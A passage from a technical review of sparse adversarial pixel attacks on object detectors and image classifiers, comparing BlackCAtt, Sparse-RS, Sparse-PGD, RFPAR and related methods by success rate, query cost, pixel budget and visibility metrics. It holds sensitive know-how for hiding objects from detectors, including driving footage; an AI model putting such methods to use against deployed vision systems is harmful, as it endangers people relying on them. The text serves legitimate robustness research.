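|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map for the detection | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Map for "no detection" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The blended map ranks pixel 2 first, whereas the detection map alone would rank pixel 1 first. The program tries several noise strengths, then refines the best attack by starting again with only the top 1% of the ranking. It adds more pixels in steps and tries weaker noise at each step, down to a twentieth of the original strength. This version needs ReX because D-RISE cannot explain "no detection".

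### Gaussian bumps on the peaks

The second algorithm needs only the detection map, so it can use either ReX or D-RISE. D-RISE doesn't produce minimal sufficient sets itself, so Navaratnarajah extracts them from its map with ReX's procedure. The program picks between 3 and 15 peaks of the map within the set and places a Gaussian bump on each, meaning a smooth hill that is highest at the peak. Adding the bumps together gives a noise strength for every position $x$:

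$$P(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\exp\left(-\frac{\|x-p_i\|^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the position of a peak, $\alpha_i$ its height on the map and $\sigma_i$ the width of the bump. The attack multiplies the noise by $P$ and adds it to the image. For a single bump with a height of 1 and a width of 5 pixels, noise of 40 at the centre falls to about 24 at 5 pixels away, 5 at 10 pixels and less than 1 at 15 pixels. The attack therefore uses the map both as a ranking to pick the peaks and as a weight to set the strength of the noise around them.

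The next table shows how often these attacks removed YOLO's detection when they used only labels and boxes. The attacked image could differ from the original by at most 0.05 in LPIPS, a measure of visible difference.

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Noise over the whole image | 0.3% |
| Noise in a band around the edge of the box | 10.0% |
| BlackCAtt, blended maps | 28.4% |
| BlackCAtt, Gaussian bumps on the ReX map | 31.2% |
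| BlackCAtt, Gaussian bumps on the D-RISE map | 32.7% |

BlackCAtt clearly beat both kinds of unguided noise, but it also tried several regions and either different numbers of peaks or different shares of the ranking. A more informative baseline would have placed the same bumps at random positions in the box and refined them the same way. Random positions were hard to beat in RPAttack's tests on sheep, at least when the number of patches was unlimited.

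The D-RISE map did about as well as the ReX map, although D-RISE does not calculate causal responsibility. A precise causal ranking may therefore matter less than finding roughly the right area. None of these attacks had a pixel budget, so they were local but not necessarily sparse.

### Guiding other attacks

When the attacker can also see confidence scores, BlackCAtt can guide another query attack. Navaratnarajah tested it with three such attacks. Sparse-RS searches at random for a small set of pixels to change. Square Attack adds noise in random squares and keeps the changes that help. The Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack, by Liang and colleagues, builds on Square Attack but reverses the sign of the noise in half of each square. At first, it also changes several squares per query.

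In Liang and colleagues' own tests on 100 COCO images, their attack cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.51 to 0.21, using about 3,300 queries per image. Square Attack cut it to 0.28 with about 3,800. On FCOS, a detector without anchors, Square Attack did slightly better. They also noticed that Square Attack's changes gathered around the objects as the number of queries grew, so a random search can find important areas without first making a map.

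BlackCAtt's guided versions can change only pixels in the minimal sufficient set. Otherwise, they have the same limits as the original attacks, including a maximum of 3,500 iterations. The table shows how often each attack removed the detection.

| Attack | YOLO, unguided | YOLO, guided | RT-DETR, unguided | RT-DETR, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS, 0.5% of pixels | 76.9% | 64.1% | 18.0% | 17.1% |
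| Square Attack | 27.7% | 24.0% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack | 17.7% | 11.2% | 2.3% | 1.5% |

These RT-DETR figures come from a separate table, so the mix-up over the single-change results does not affect them.

Guidance lowered the success rate in all six comparisons. This is unsurprising, because the unguided attack can make every change the guided one can, and many others. A saliency map can speed up the search, but using it as a strict mask rules out some solutions.

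In return, guidance made the changes much less visible. For Sparse-RS, the average LPIPS distance fell from 0.241 to 0.065 on YOLO and from 0.255 to 0.051 on RT-DETR. Both versions changed 0.5% of the pixels, and on YOLO the size of the changes (L2) was also the same, so the difference must come from where the changes were. The distance is probably lower with guidance because guidance confines the changes to one small area, while unguided Sparse-RS can scatter them over the whole picture.

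Saliency guidance cut the share of the image that Square Attack changed on YOLO from 98.7% to 7.2%. But 7.2% of a 640 × 640 image is about 29,500 pixels, so guided Square Attack is sparse only compared with the unguided version. Guided Sparse-RS can change at most 0.5% of the image, which makes it a truly sparse, saliency-guided attack on a detector.

The averages appear to cover only successful attacks. Guided Sparse-RS failed on 35.9% of the YOLO images. If each failure had counted as 3,500 queries, the average would be at least 1,256, but the reported average is 268. The two LPIPS averages therefore come from different groups of images, though this is unlikely to explain much of the gap between them. Judging by the reported spread, leaving out the most visibly altered sixth of the unguided successes would lower their average LPIPS only to about 0.2.

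Guidance can still help an attacker who must keep visible changes small. Navaratnarajah's success curves show guided attacks succeeding more often than unguided ones when only very small distortions are allowed, but less often when the limit is looser.

BlackCAtt also has its own score-based attack, which places Gaussian bumps and changes 0.5% of the pixels. It removed 58.2% of YOLO's detections, fewer than either version of Sparse-RS, but needed only 133 queries per success, compared with 432 for unguided Sparse-RS. On RT-DETR, BlackCAtt's attack succeeded in 17.4% of cases, about as often as guided Sparse-RS.

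### Pictures with several objects

A smaller test used images in which YOLO detected more than one object. Unguided Sparse-RS removed a detection in only 13.0% of cases, the guided version in 13.1%, and BlackCAtt's own sparse attack in 16.0%. Guidance again reduced the visible change, lowering LPIPS from 0.244 to 0.118.

Navaratnarajah calls these results similar to the main ones. The methods do compare in roughly the same way, but Sparse-RS succeeds about a sixth as often as it did on images with one object. The paper gives the test size as 200 images, but 13.1% of 200 is not a whole number, so the percentages may count something else, such as detections. Either way, the main results probably overstate how well these attacks would work on a busy street.

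### What does the map cost?

Making the saliency map and extracting the pixel set takes about 2,125 extra calls to the detector per image. Navaratnarajah points out that an attacker can reuse the result for other attacks on the same image. The number of attacks needed to make up for the extra calls depends on how many calls each attack saves.

Guided Sparse-RS needed an average of 268 queries for a successful removal on YOLO, 164 fewer than the 432 needed by unguided Sparse-RS. Counting the queries used to build the map, the first guided attack takes 2,393, more than five times as many as the unguided one. The attacker would have to use the map for about 13 such attacks on the same photograph to make up for the queries used to build it. With Square Attack on RT-DETR, guidance saves more, about 350 queries per success, so seven attacks would be enough.

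Few attackers need to remove the same object from the same photograph 13 times, but they might use the map once for each of the study's three goals, which were to remove a detection, change its label and add a false detection. With Sparse-RS on YOLO, guidance from the map would save 164 queries on the first goal and 288 on the second but add 69 on the third. The net saving of 383 queries is less than a fifth of the number needed to make the map.

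Guidance looks even less efficient when failures are counted. If every failed removal uses all 3,500 iterations at one query each, unguided Sparse-RS needs about 1,140 queries per image on YOLO, while guided Sparse-RS needs about 1,430 because it fails more often. Reusing the map would then never make up for the queries used to create it. Reuse makes sense mainly for an attacker who gives up early on difficult images, or who cares more about how visible the attack is than about how many queries it takes.

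A map that took fewer queries would change this calculation. The method in *You Only Explain Once* explains all the objects in an image at once. Each time it divides a region, it tests combinations of parts until it finds a sufficient one, then discards the other parts and divides only the ones it kept. For ten objects on YOLO, it needed 271 queries, compared with 2,071 for the standard ReX procedure. If the map took 271 queries, two guided Sparse-RS removals would save enough queries to offset it. But the method discards everything outside the boxes, and the sets it finds may be larger than necessary.

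### Does the attack explain itself?

Navaratnarajah argues that BlackCAtt's attacks are explainable because they change only the cause of a detection. If the cause changes, it is unsurprising that the detection may change too. But a detection can have several sufficient causes, as the paper acknowledges.

An attack that ruins one sufficient set can leave another intact, in which case the detector should still find the object. Navaratnarajah suggests this as one reason BlackCAtt, which attacks only one set, often fails. But the same reasoning makes its successes harder to explain, because if the object disappears while a second set is intact, damage to the first set can't be the whole explanation.

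Image classifiers often have such backup sets. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, searched 3,923 ImageNet photographs for sets that do not overlap and found more than one set in 3,590 of them. Some were unexpected. In a picture of a tennis player, the classifier gave the label "racket" from part of the player's shorts alone, with slightly higher confidence than from two areas that included the racket.

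Something similar probably happens in detectors. *You Only Explain Once* shows three explanations for one apple, though these may overlap. It also shows a case where a detector reported a person from a foot alone. Navaratnarajah knows of no tool that systematically finds several sets for a detector, so nobody knows how common multiple sets are.

But many backup sets may be too weak to matter. When Chockler and colleagues counted only sets that kept at least 90% of the classifier's original confidence, the number of photographs with more than one fell to 1,871, just under half. In an extreme example from Kelly and Chockler, a small part of a photograph was enough for the label "washbasin", but with a confidence of 0.04 compared with 0.60 for the whole image. A detector would normally discard a box with such a low score. If the backup sets are all this weak, destroying the main set could still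 explain why the object disappears.

Masking only the attacked set would test more directly whether it is necessary as well as sufficient. In the washbasin photograph, Kelly and Chockler found a larger set that was both, and masking it changed the classifier's label to "toilet seat". Navaratnarajah expects such sets to make BlackCAtt more successful. These sets would also give a better explanation of its successes.

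The noise itself could also cause the disappearance by creating a misleading pattern instead of just destroying evidence. If so, the same noise on nearby pixels outside the sufficient set might work equally well. Adding noise to an equal number of pixels elsewhere in the object would show whether the sufficient set matters, but the published comparisons do not include this control. BlackCAtt therefore shows which pixels it changed and that the detector could recognise the object from them alone, but the explanation for the disappearance remains a hypothesis.

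### Three detectors, attacked separately

BlackCAtt worked to some extent on all three detectors. For each one, it made new maps, found new pixel sets and built new attacks using that detector's own outputs, so this did not test transfer. Navaratnarajah does not report testing an image built on YOLO against RT-DETR, or the reverse.

Liang and colleagues tested whether their rectangle attack transfers between detectors. Images built by querying Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 0.45 to 0.22, slightly below the 0.24 from querying YOLOv3 directly. The attack used the detector's predicted boxes to narrow its search and had no limit on how many pixels it could change. The result therefore shows that images from a query attack can transfer, but not that sparse, saliency-guided images do.

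An attacker might also transfer only the map. They could make it on their own detector, where 2,125 calls are easy to make, and then use it to guide a query attack on the target. This would avoid most of BlackCAtt's extra calls to the target, provided that the two detectors rely on similar pixels. Researchers could test whether detectors do by comparing the pixel sets of YOLO, Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR on the same photographs.

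## How few pixels are enough?

Several attacks have hidden most of the objects in a photograph from a detector by changing less than 1% of the photograph's pixels. RPAttack, for example, changed 0.32% on average to hide every object from two detectors. It is hard to say which attack needs the fewest pixels, because papers report their pixel budgets in different units and use different images. A successful attack shows only that the pixels it changed were enough, and a better search might have found a smaller set.

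### One unit for every budget

A 640 × 640 image has 409,600 pixels, each with three colour values, for a total of 1,228,800 values. The table converts five kinds of budget into pixels.

| Budget as a paper might state it | Pixels | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 pixels | 1,600 | 0.39% |
| 0.5% of the image | 2,048 | 0.50% |
| 2,048 colour values, three at each changed pixel | 683 | 0.17% |
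| 5% of an object that fills a tenth of the image | 2,048 | 0.50% |
| 100 patches of 4 × 4 pixels | at most 1,600 | 0.39% |

The conversion from colour values to pixels is exact only if the attack changes all three colours at every chosen pixel. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) warn in *Sparse-RS* that budgets counted in pixels and in colour values are not directly comparable. Their attack left a ResNet-50 classifier wrong on 95.8% of images with a budget of 50 whole pixels, compared with 88.8% for 50 colour values.

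Even when budgets are reported in the same unit, a pixel count is hard to interpret without the size of the objects. A budget of 2,048 pixels is 5% of a bus that fills a tenth of the image, but about half of a distant pedestrian's 40 × 100 pixel box. The number of objects also matters, since ten objects sharing that budget would get about 205 pixels each.

The size of the original photograph also matters, because resizing weakens isolated changes. Shrinking a 1920 × 1200 photograph to 640 × 400 turns every nine pixels into one.

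### Sparse-RS: swap pixels and keep what works

Sparse-RS is a query attack that searches for pixel positions at random. It starts with as many random pixels as the budget allows and sets each of their colour channels to either zero or the maximum. At every step, it swaps some of these pixels for new random ones and queries the model. It keeps the swap only if the model comes closer to a mistake.

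The attack swaps fewer pixels at a time as the search goes on. With a budget of 50 pixels and a starting share of 0.3, it swaps 15 at first and only one or two near the end.

This search is efficient because it builds on every improvement. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives an idealised example of a 1,024-pixel image in which 50 pixels are helpful to the attacker. The attacker may change 20 pixels and needs ten helpful ones among them. Picking a new random set each time would succeed at most about once in 70 million tries. Swapping one pixel at a time and keeping the improvements takes about 300 steps on average.

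Croce and colleagues compared Sparse-RS with white-box attacks on two ImageNet classifiers. Each attack could change 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image. The table gives the share of images misclassified, including those misclassified without an attack.

| Attack | Access | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA-CE | White-box | 42.6% | 39.6% |
| PGD0 | White-box | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| Sparse-RS | Queries | 98.2% | 95.8% |

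JSMA-CE is a simplified JSMA that computes its saliency map from a single gradient and changes the highest-ranked pixels. It did less than half as well as a random search that used no map. So the gradient was a poor guide for choosing a set of 50 pixels, at least when the attack followed the ranking this directly.

### Sparse-PGD: let gradients move the mask

*Sparse-PGD* uses gradients in a less direct way. The attack gives every pixel a continuous score and changes only the pixels with the highest scores, up to the budget. After each step, it adjusts the scores using the gradient. Suppose the budget is two pixels:

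| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| In the mask? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gradient step | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Score after | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| In the mask? | Yes | No | Yes | No |

A step a tenth as large would have left the mask unchanged, because pixel 2 would still have ranked above pixel 3. The search can get stuck this way, so the attack draws new random scores if the mask stays the same for three steps in a row. Like AFOG's learned attention map, the scores develop during the attack, but the cut-off makes this attack sparse.

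The attack also uses the gradient to adjust the colours. One version updates only the pixels in the mask, while the other also updates pixels outside it so that they already have useful colours if they enter the mask later. Neither version is always better, so the paper combines both with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. An image counts as broken if any of the three attacks succeeds.

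*Sparse-PGD* mostly experiments on classifiers, but it also tests a detector, the medium-sized YOLOv8-M, which had an mAP of 55.1 on clean COCO images at 640 × 640. The table gives the detector's mAP under attack. SAIF is another white-box attack that optimises a mask and colours.

| Budget | Sparse-RS | SAIF | Sparse-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 scattered pixels (0.39%) | 17.1 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
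| 3,200 scattered pixels (0.78%) | 8.1 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 100 patches of 4 × 4 | 47.1 | not tested | 40.1 |
| 200 patches of 4 × 4 | 40.8 | not tested | 34.5 |

With scattered pixels, the best white-box attack beat Sparse-RS by only about 1.5 points. Gradients helped more with patches, where the lead was 6 to 7 points.

Spreading the pixels out mattered much more than having gradients. Sparse-PGD did far more damage with 1,600 scattered pixels than with 200 patches covering up to 3,200 pixels. *Sparse-PGD* suggests that scattered pixels work better because these images contain several objects. The lines and grids in the 2020 contest had a similar advantage over solid blocks.

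Changing the same share of pixels also seems to harm a detector less than a classifier. Changing 0.4% of the pixels cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 83.0% to 0.2%, while YOLOv8-M kept more than a quarter of its mAP. Accuracy and mAP are different measures, so this is only a rough comparison.

### RFPAR: learn where to change by trial and reward

*Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks* (Song, Ko and Jung, 2025) introduces the Remember and Forget Pixel Attack (RFPAR), a sparse query attack on classifiers and detectors. RFPAR uses reinforcement learning to choose the pixels, and it needs confidence scores but no saliency map.

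A small neural network takes the image as input and outputs a batch of pixels to change, with a position and an extreme colour for each. The attack queries the detector with the changed image and computes a reward, which is the total drop in confidence plus the number of objects removed. Suppose three objects have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the changed image lowers the first two to 0.7 and 0.4. The drops add up to 0.6, and one object has fallen below the threshold of 0.5, so the reward is 1.6.

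The network learns from these rewards, and the attack stores the best image so far. When the reward has not improved for a while, the attack resets the network and restarts from the stored image with a new batch of pixels. The reset keeps the network from repeating a pattern that no longer helps.

The size of a batch is the average of the image's height and width, multiplied by a chosen rate. At a rate of 0.05, a 640 × 480 photograph gets 28 new pixels per round. Song and colleagues tested rates from 0.01 to 0.05 with COCO images on two transformer detectors, DDQ and Deformable DETR, and two convolutional detectors, YOLOv8n and ATSS. The pixel counts in the table are their L0 averages divided by three.

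| Detector | Objects removed, rate 0.01 | Pixels | Objects removed, rate 0.05 | Pixels | mAP, clean → rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 65% | 174 | 91% | 681 | 0.398 → 0.111 |
| DDQ | 60% | 130 | 83% | 593 | 0.376 → 0.054 |
| ATSS | 74% | 164 | 92% | 691 | 0.227 → 0.006 |
| Deformable DETR | 61% | 111 | 78% | 425 | 0.339 → 0.073 |

On all four detectors, fewer than 200 pixels were enough to remove most of the objects. Removing more objects took many more pixels. On YOLOv8n, increasing the removal rate from 65% to 91% took about four times as many.

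Dividing by three assumes that L0 counts colour values. Song and colleagues define it as the number of non-zero elements in the perturbation, which has three elements per pixel. Their results for an older attack, OnePixel, support this reading, because its L0 is 15 on every classifier, which matches five pixels with three colour values each.

However, they also report that the attack changed only 0.02% of the image area on COCO. That would be about 61 pixels in a 640 × 480 photograph, whereas 681 pixels would be 0.22%. The 0.22% figure is more plausible because, at 28 pixels per round, changing 61 pixels would take only about two rounds, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 1,254 queries per image.

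Song and colleagues also attacked YOLOv8 on frames from Argoverse, a driving dataset with images of 1920 × 1200 pixels. RFPAR removed 94% of the objects by changing 0.10% of the area, or about 2,300 pixels, but mAP fell by only 0.05. Song and colleagues explain that mAP averages over classes, so removing many objects of one class may change it little. All the frames came from one video, so the result may not hold for other streets.

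RFPAR appears to need fewer queries than earlier attacks. It lowered YOLO's mAP by 0.29 with 1,270 queries, while the Parallel Rectangle Flip Attack lowered it by 0.21 with 2,949. But this comparison probably mixes two detectors, because RFPAR attacked YOLOv8n and the 0.21 drop matches what Liang and colleagues measured on YOLOv3.

### When can an attack trust the gradient?

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured how well gradients predict the effect of the large changes that a sparse attack makes. It paused searches partway through, used the gradient to predict the effect of changing each pixel, and then made the change to measure its actual effect. It tested only classifiers, 12 trained on CIFAR-10's small images and five on ImageNet.

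The gradient was bad at predicting how much a new pixel would help the attack. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine of the CIFAR-10 models, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on the ImageNet models. On two ImageNet models trained to resist attacks, changing a pixel ranked in the top 0.1% even hurt the attack on average, making the correct answer more secure.

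The gradient was much better at predicting which changed pixels could be removed from the attack than which new ones to add. On the four attack-resistant ImageNet models, the rank correlation was 0.63 to 0.65 for removing a pixel and 0.06 to 0.12 for adding one. The gradient also helped in choosing colours. Of the eight extreme colours, the one selected using the gradient was the best in 15% to 23% of cases on ImageNet and 26% to 36% on the nine CIFAR-10 models, compared with 12.5% by chance.

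The paper turns these findings into an attack called Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). It swaps pixels as Sparse-RS does, but with a few differences:

- It prefers new pixels with a high gradient ranking, but only loosely.
- It follows the gradient more closely when choosing which pixels to drop.
- It sets each new pixel to the colour that the gradient suggests.
- It doesn't propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap.

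Like Sparse-RS, GRS keeps a swap only if the model's actual output moves closer to a mistake. This rule mattered most. When GRS accepted every swap, the attack failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more of the images.

GRS was stronger than the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble, or within one percentage point of it, in 17 of 18 settings, and was significantly stronger in eight. It also needed less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation.

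The same tests show that a fixed saliency ranking can perform badly. GreedyPixel ranks the pixels once, on the clean image. When the researchers limited it to the top 50 pixels, a standard ResNet-50 still classified 42.2% of the images correctly, compared with 5.3% under Sparse-RS and 3.3% under GRS. GreedyPixel was not designed for such a tight budget.

These results suggest that a saliency map is more useful as a loose guide to which pixels to change, updated during the attack, than as a final list. It is an open question whether this also holds for detectors, whose many overlapping candidate boxes could make the gradient more or less reliable.

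### Why every figure is an upper bound

If an attack hides an object by changing 600 pixels, the smallest sufficient number is at most 600. Proving that 599 are not enough would require ruling out every set of 599 pixels in every combination of colours, which is impossible in practice. Zhou and colleagues describe their search for small sets as a heuristic.

Better searches often find smaller sets of pixels. Zhou and colleagues' attack on classifiers learns how to restore changed pixels. After it had practised on 40 images, the median number of colour values it changed on a fixed set of test images fell from 165 to 23. RPAttack's last pass also restored some pixels while keeping the objects hidden. RFPAR has no step for restoring pixels, so some of the 681 pixels it changed on YOLOv8n may be unnecessary.

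Some attacks don't minimize the number of pixels they change. Sparse-RS always changes as many as its budget allows, so the experimenter chooses its pixel count.

A failed attack is also weak evidence that a model can withstand a given number of changed pixels. In the GRS study, one classifier trained to resist sparse attacks still classified 80.5% of images correctly after the better version of Sparse-PGD had changed 20 pixels. Under GRS, with the same pixel limit, it classified only 58.0% correctly. Anyone who had run only Sparse-PGD would have greatly overestimated the number of pixels needed to fool the classifier.

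An average pixel count can also obscure failures. RFPAR changed an average of about 681 pixels per image on YOLOv8n, but the detector still found 9% of the objects, so the result gives no upper bound on the number of pixels needed to hide those objects.

### Results on detectors side by side

*Stealthy adversarial perturbation generation method for object detection* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents a white-box attack with a low L0 norm, designed mainly to make changes that people would not notice rather than to change as few pixels as possible. The attack favours textured areas, where changes are harder to see, and then reduces the number of changed pixels. It lowered the mAP of four detectors to below 9% on COCO and VOC.

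Ding and colleagues report an L0 norm below 0.239, which must be a share of the pixels rather than a count because it is less than one. In a 640 × 640 image, the attack changed up to about 98,000 pixels if the figure is a fraction (23.9%), or about 979 if it is a percentage (0.239%). A fraction seems more likely because the attack relies on many faint changes.

The attack in *Local pixel attack based on sensitive pixel location* searches satellite and aerial images for sensitive pixels and changes less than 4% of each image on average.

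The next table compares the main results on detectors. Rows with the same letter use the same kind of images and the same measure of success, so they can be compared. A row with a dash cannot be compared with any other.

| Attack | Detector and images | Image size | Pixels changed | Access | Outcome | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD | YOLOv8-M, COCO | 640 × 640 | 1,600 (0.39%) | White-box | mAP 55.1 → 15.5 | A |
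| Sparse-RS | YOLOv8-M, COCO | 640 × 640 | 1,600 (0.39%) | Queries | mAP 55.1 → 17.1 | A |
| Sparse-PGD, 4 × 4 patches | YOLOv8-M, COCO | 640 × 640 | Up to 1,600 (0.39%) | White-box | mAP 55.1 → 40.1 | A |
| RFPAR | YOLOv8n, COCO | Typically 640 × 480 | About 681 (0.22%) | Queries | 91% of objects removed | B |
| RFPAR | Deformable DETR, COCO | Typically 640 × 480 | About 425 (0.14%) | Queries | 78% of objects removed | B |
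| RFPAR | YOLOv8, one Argoverse video | 1920 × 1200 | About 2,300 (0.10%) | Queries | 94% of objects removed | – |
| RPAttack | YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, VOC | Typically 500 × 375 | About 600 (0.32%) | White-box | All objects removed | – |
| Bao's crosses | YOLOv4, COCO | 500 × 500 | At most 1,950 (0.78%) | White-box | At least 80% of boxes removed | – |
| Optimised outline | DETR, people in COCO | Varies | Up to 5% of each person | White-box | 5.2% of people still detected | – |
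| Ding and colleagues | Four detectors, COCO and VOC | Varies | Probably up to 23.9% | White-box | mAP below 9% | – |

The table omits the Sparse Category-wise Attack on CenterNet because its reported averages are inconsistent with its example images. Of the attacks listed, only RPAttack uses a saliency map to choose its starting positions, and none of the outcomes measures transfer between models.

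The attacks rank differently depending on whether we measure the share of the image changed or the number of pixels changed. RFPAR's attack on Argoverse changed the smallest share of the image in the table, but it changed more pixels than any other attack with a known count.

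## How visible are sparse changes?

A sparse attack can change very few pixels and still be obvious, because it can give those pixels any colour. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, show one photograph after three attacks on a classifier. The first changed only 0.04% of the pixels, but with no limit on their colours, so they stand out clearly. The other two each changed 2.7%. One is also easy to see, but the other is hard to spot even when enlarged, because it changed the brightness only slightly and kept to textured areas.

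### How much change fits into 0.5% of the pixels?

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) summarises how much an image has changed. It is the square root of the average squared change over all pixels, including the unchanged ones. If an attack changes a share $s$ of the pixels by an amount $A$ each, then

$$\text{RMSE}=A\sqrt{s},\qquad 255\times\sqrt{0.005}\approx 18$$

Changing 0.5% of the pixels by the full range gives the same RMSE as changing every pixel by 18, which is more than twice the limit of 8 in the dense attack AFOG. For the same RMSE as changing every pixel by 8, a sparse attack could change only about 0.1% of the pixels by the full range, or about 400 pixels in a 640 × 640 image.

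Only a black or white pixel can change by the full range. A mid-grey pixel can change by at most 128, and changing 0.5% of an image's pixels by that much would give an RMSE of about 9. Attacks like Sparse-RS, which set each colour channel of the pixels they change to zero or the maximum, typically give an RMSE between 9 and 18 at the same sparsity.

Two images with the same RMSE can look very different. A change of 18 at every pixel looks like film grain, while a sparse change with the same RMSE looks like bright and dark specks about 14 pixels apart.

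### PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts the squared error on a logarithmic scale, where higher values mean more similar images:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{RMSE}^2}$$

An RMSE of 18 gives a PSNR of 23 decibels, and an RMSE of 8 gives 30. PSNR ignores position, so a white pixel on a dark wall counts the same as one on a gravel path if both changes are the same size.

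The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, usually 11 × 11 pixels, and averages the results. For windows $x$ and $y$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, it is

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\times\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

The constants, about 6.5 and 58.5, keep the fractions stable. Identical windows score 1. If an attack brightens one pixel by 100 in a flat grey window where all pixels have equal weight, SSIM falls to about 0.42. In a heavily textured window with a variance of 2,000, the same change to a pixel of average brightness lowers SSIM only to 0.98. Unlike PSNR, SSIM therefore accounts for how texture hides changes.

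SSIM is weak for measuring sparse attacks because it averages over the whole image. The next table compares three arrangements of 2,048 pixels (0.5% of a 640 × 640 image), each changed by the full range.

| Arrangement | PSNR | Share of SSIM windows affected |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 23 dB | 45% |
| Four separate lines, 512 pixels long and one pixel thick | 23 dB | 5.6% |
| One block of 64 × 32 pixels | 23 dB | 0.8% |

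Even if the similarity dropped to zero in every window that the block touches, the average for the whole image would stay above 0.99. Yet a viewer would be unlikely to miss a solid block in the wrong colour. The lines also keep the average higher than scattered pixels do, although they form a pattern that is easy to notice.

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) runs both images through a network trained to classify images, such as AlexNet, and measures the distance between their internal features. A score of 0 means no difference. LPIPS agrees better with human judgements than PSNR or SSIM on ordinary distortions such as blur. But like them, it averages over positions, so a compact cluster of changed pixels may score low just because the rest of the image is intact. Isolated bright pixels and thin lines can also strongly affect the network's early layers, which respond to spots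 and edges, so the score may not match what a person notices.

LPIPS can also be fooled, like any other network. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal (2023) took two distorted versions of an image and imperceptibly altered the one closer to the original until the metric scored the other as closer. Every metric in the study was vulnerable, including to the sparse One-pixel attack.

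### What Winter and colleagues measured

Winter and colleagues calculated these scores for attacks on detectors, using VOC photographs. The table shows averages for three of the attacks, all of them dense. OSFD distorts a detector's internal features, EBAD makes detectors mislabel objects, and PhantomSponges creates false boxes.

| Attack | Largest change (L∞) | L2 | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
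| OSFD, built on YOLOv3 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| EBAD, limit of 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| EBAD, limit of 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| EBAD, limit of 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| PhantomSponges | 90 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

OSFD had the smallest L∞ in the benchmark, but its LPIPS (0.19 in the paper's text) was nearly double that of EBAD with a limit of 10. PhantomSponges had three times the L∞ of EBAD with a limit of 30 but a much lower LPIPS. Winter and colleagues conclude that L∞ is a poor measure of visibility and recommend LPIPS.

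Part of OSFD's score probably comes from resizing. The attack resizes the image. Winter and colleagues measured L∞ before restoring the original size, and measured the other scores afterwards. In a 500 × 500 image, a change of at most 7 in every colour value gives an L2 of at most about 6,060. VOC photographs are no larger than that, yet OSFD's average L2 was 8,256, so resizing must have added to the difference.

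Winter and colleagues also found that LPIPS mostly rises with L2, and suggested limiting L2 instead of L∞. An L2 limit may not work for sparse attacks, because when BlackCAtt guided Sparse-RS on YOLO, LPIPS fell sharply while L2 stayed the same.

Their impression was that changes are hard to see when the average LPIPS is below 0.2 and leave visible artefacts when it is above 0.3. They describe this as purely empirical and say that finding a real threshold would take an in-depth study. The scores also vary a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 0.14 for EBAD at a limit of 30. Since the impression comes from dense attacks, an LPIPS of 0.1 is not enough to call a sparse attack invisible. A few white pixels on a dark road could score that low and still be easy to see.

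### SAIF: limiting both number and size

An attack can avoid bright specks by limiting the size of each change as well as the number. Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues (2022), in *SAIF*, introduce a white-box attack of this kind on classifiers. (Imtiaz and colleagues published the work in a journal in 2025, but the figures here come from the earlier version.) The attack looks for a mask $s$ and a perturbation $p$ that solve

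$$\max_{s,p}\;\Phi(x+s\odot p,\,c)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i s_i\le k,\quad 0\le s_i\le 1,\quad |p_i|\le\epsilon$$

Here $x$ is the clean image and $\Phi$ is the classifier's loss for the correct class $c$. This loss grows as the classifier's confidence in $c$ falls. The number $k$ limits how many colour values change, and $\epsilon$ limits how much each one changes. Mask entries can take any value between 0 and 1, so the attack can adjust them gradually with gradients.

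SAIF solves this with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. At each step, it uses the gradient to find the best extreme solution, which has a mask of 1 at the $k$ most useful positions and 0 elsewhere, and changes of $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. It then moves part of the way there. Any point between two allowed solutions is also allowed, so the attack never breaks its limits and never has to project the image back inside them. In this example, $k$ is 2 and the attack moves halfway:

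| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask before | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Best extreme mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mask after | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

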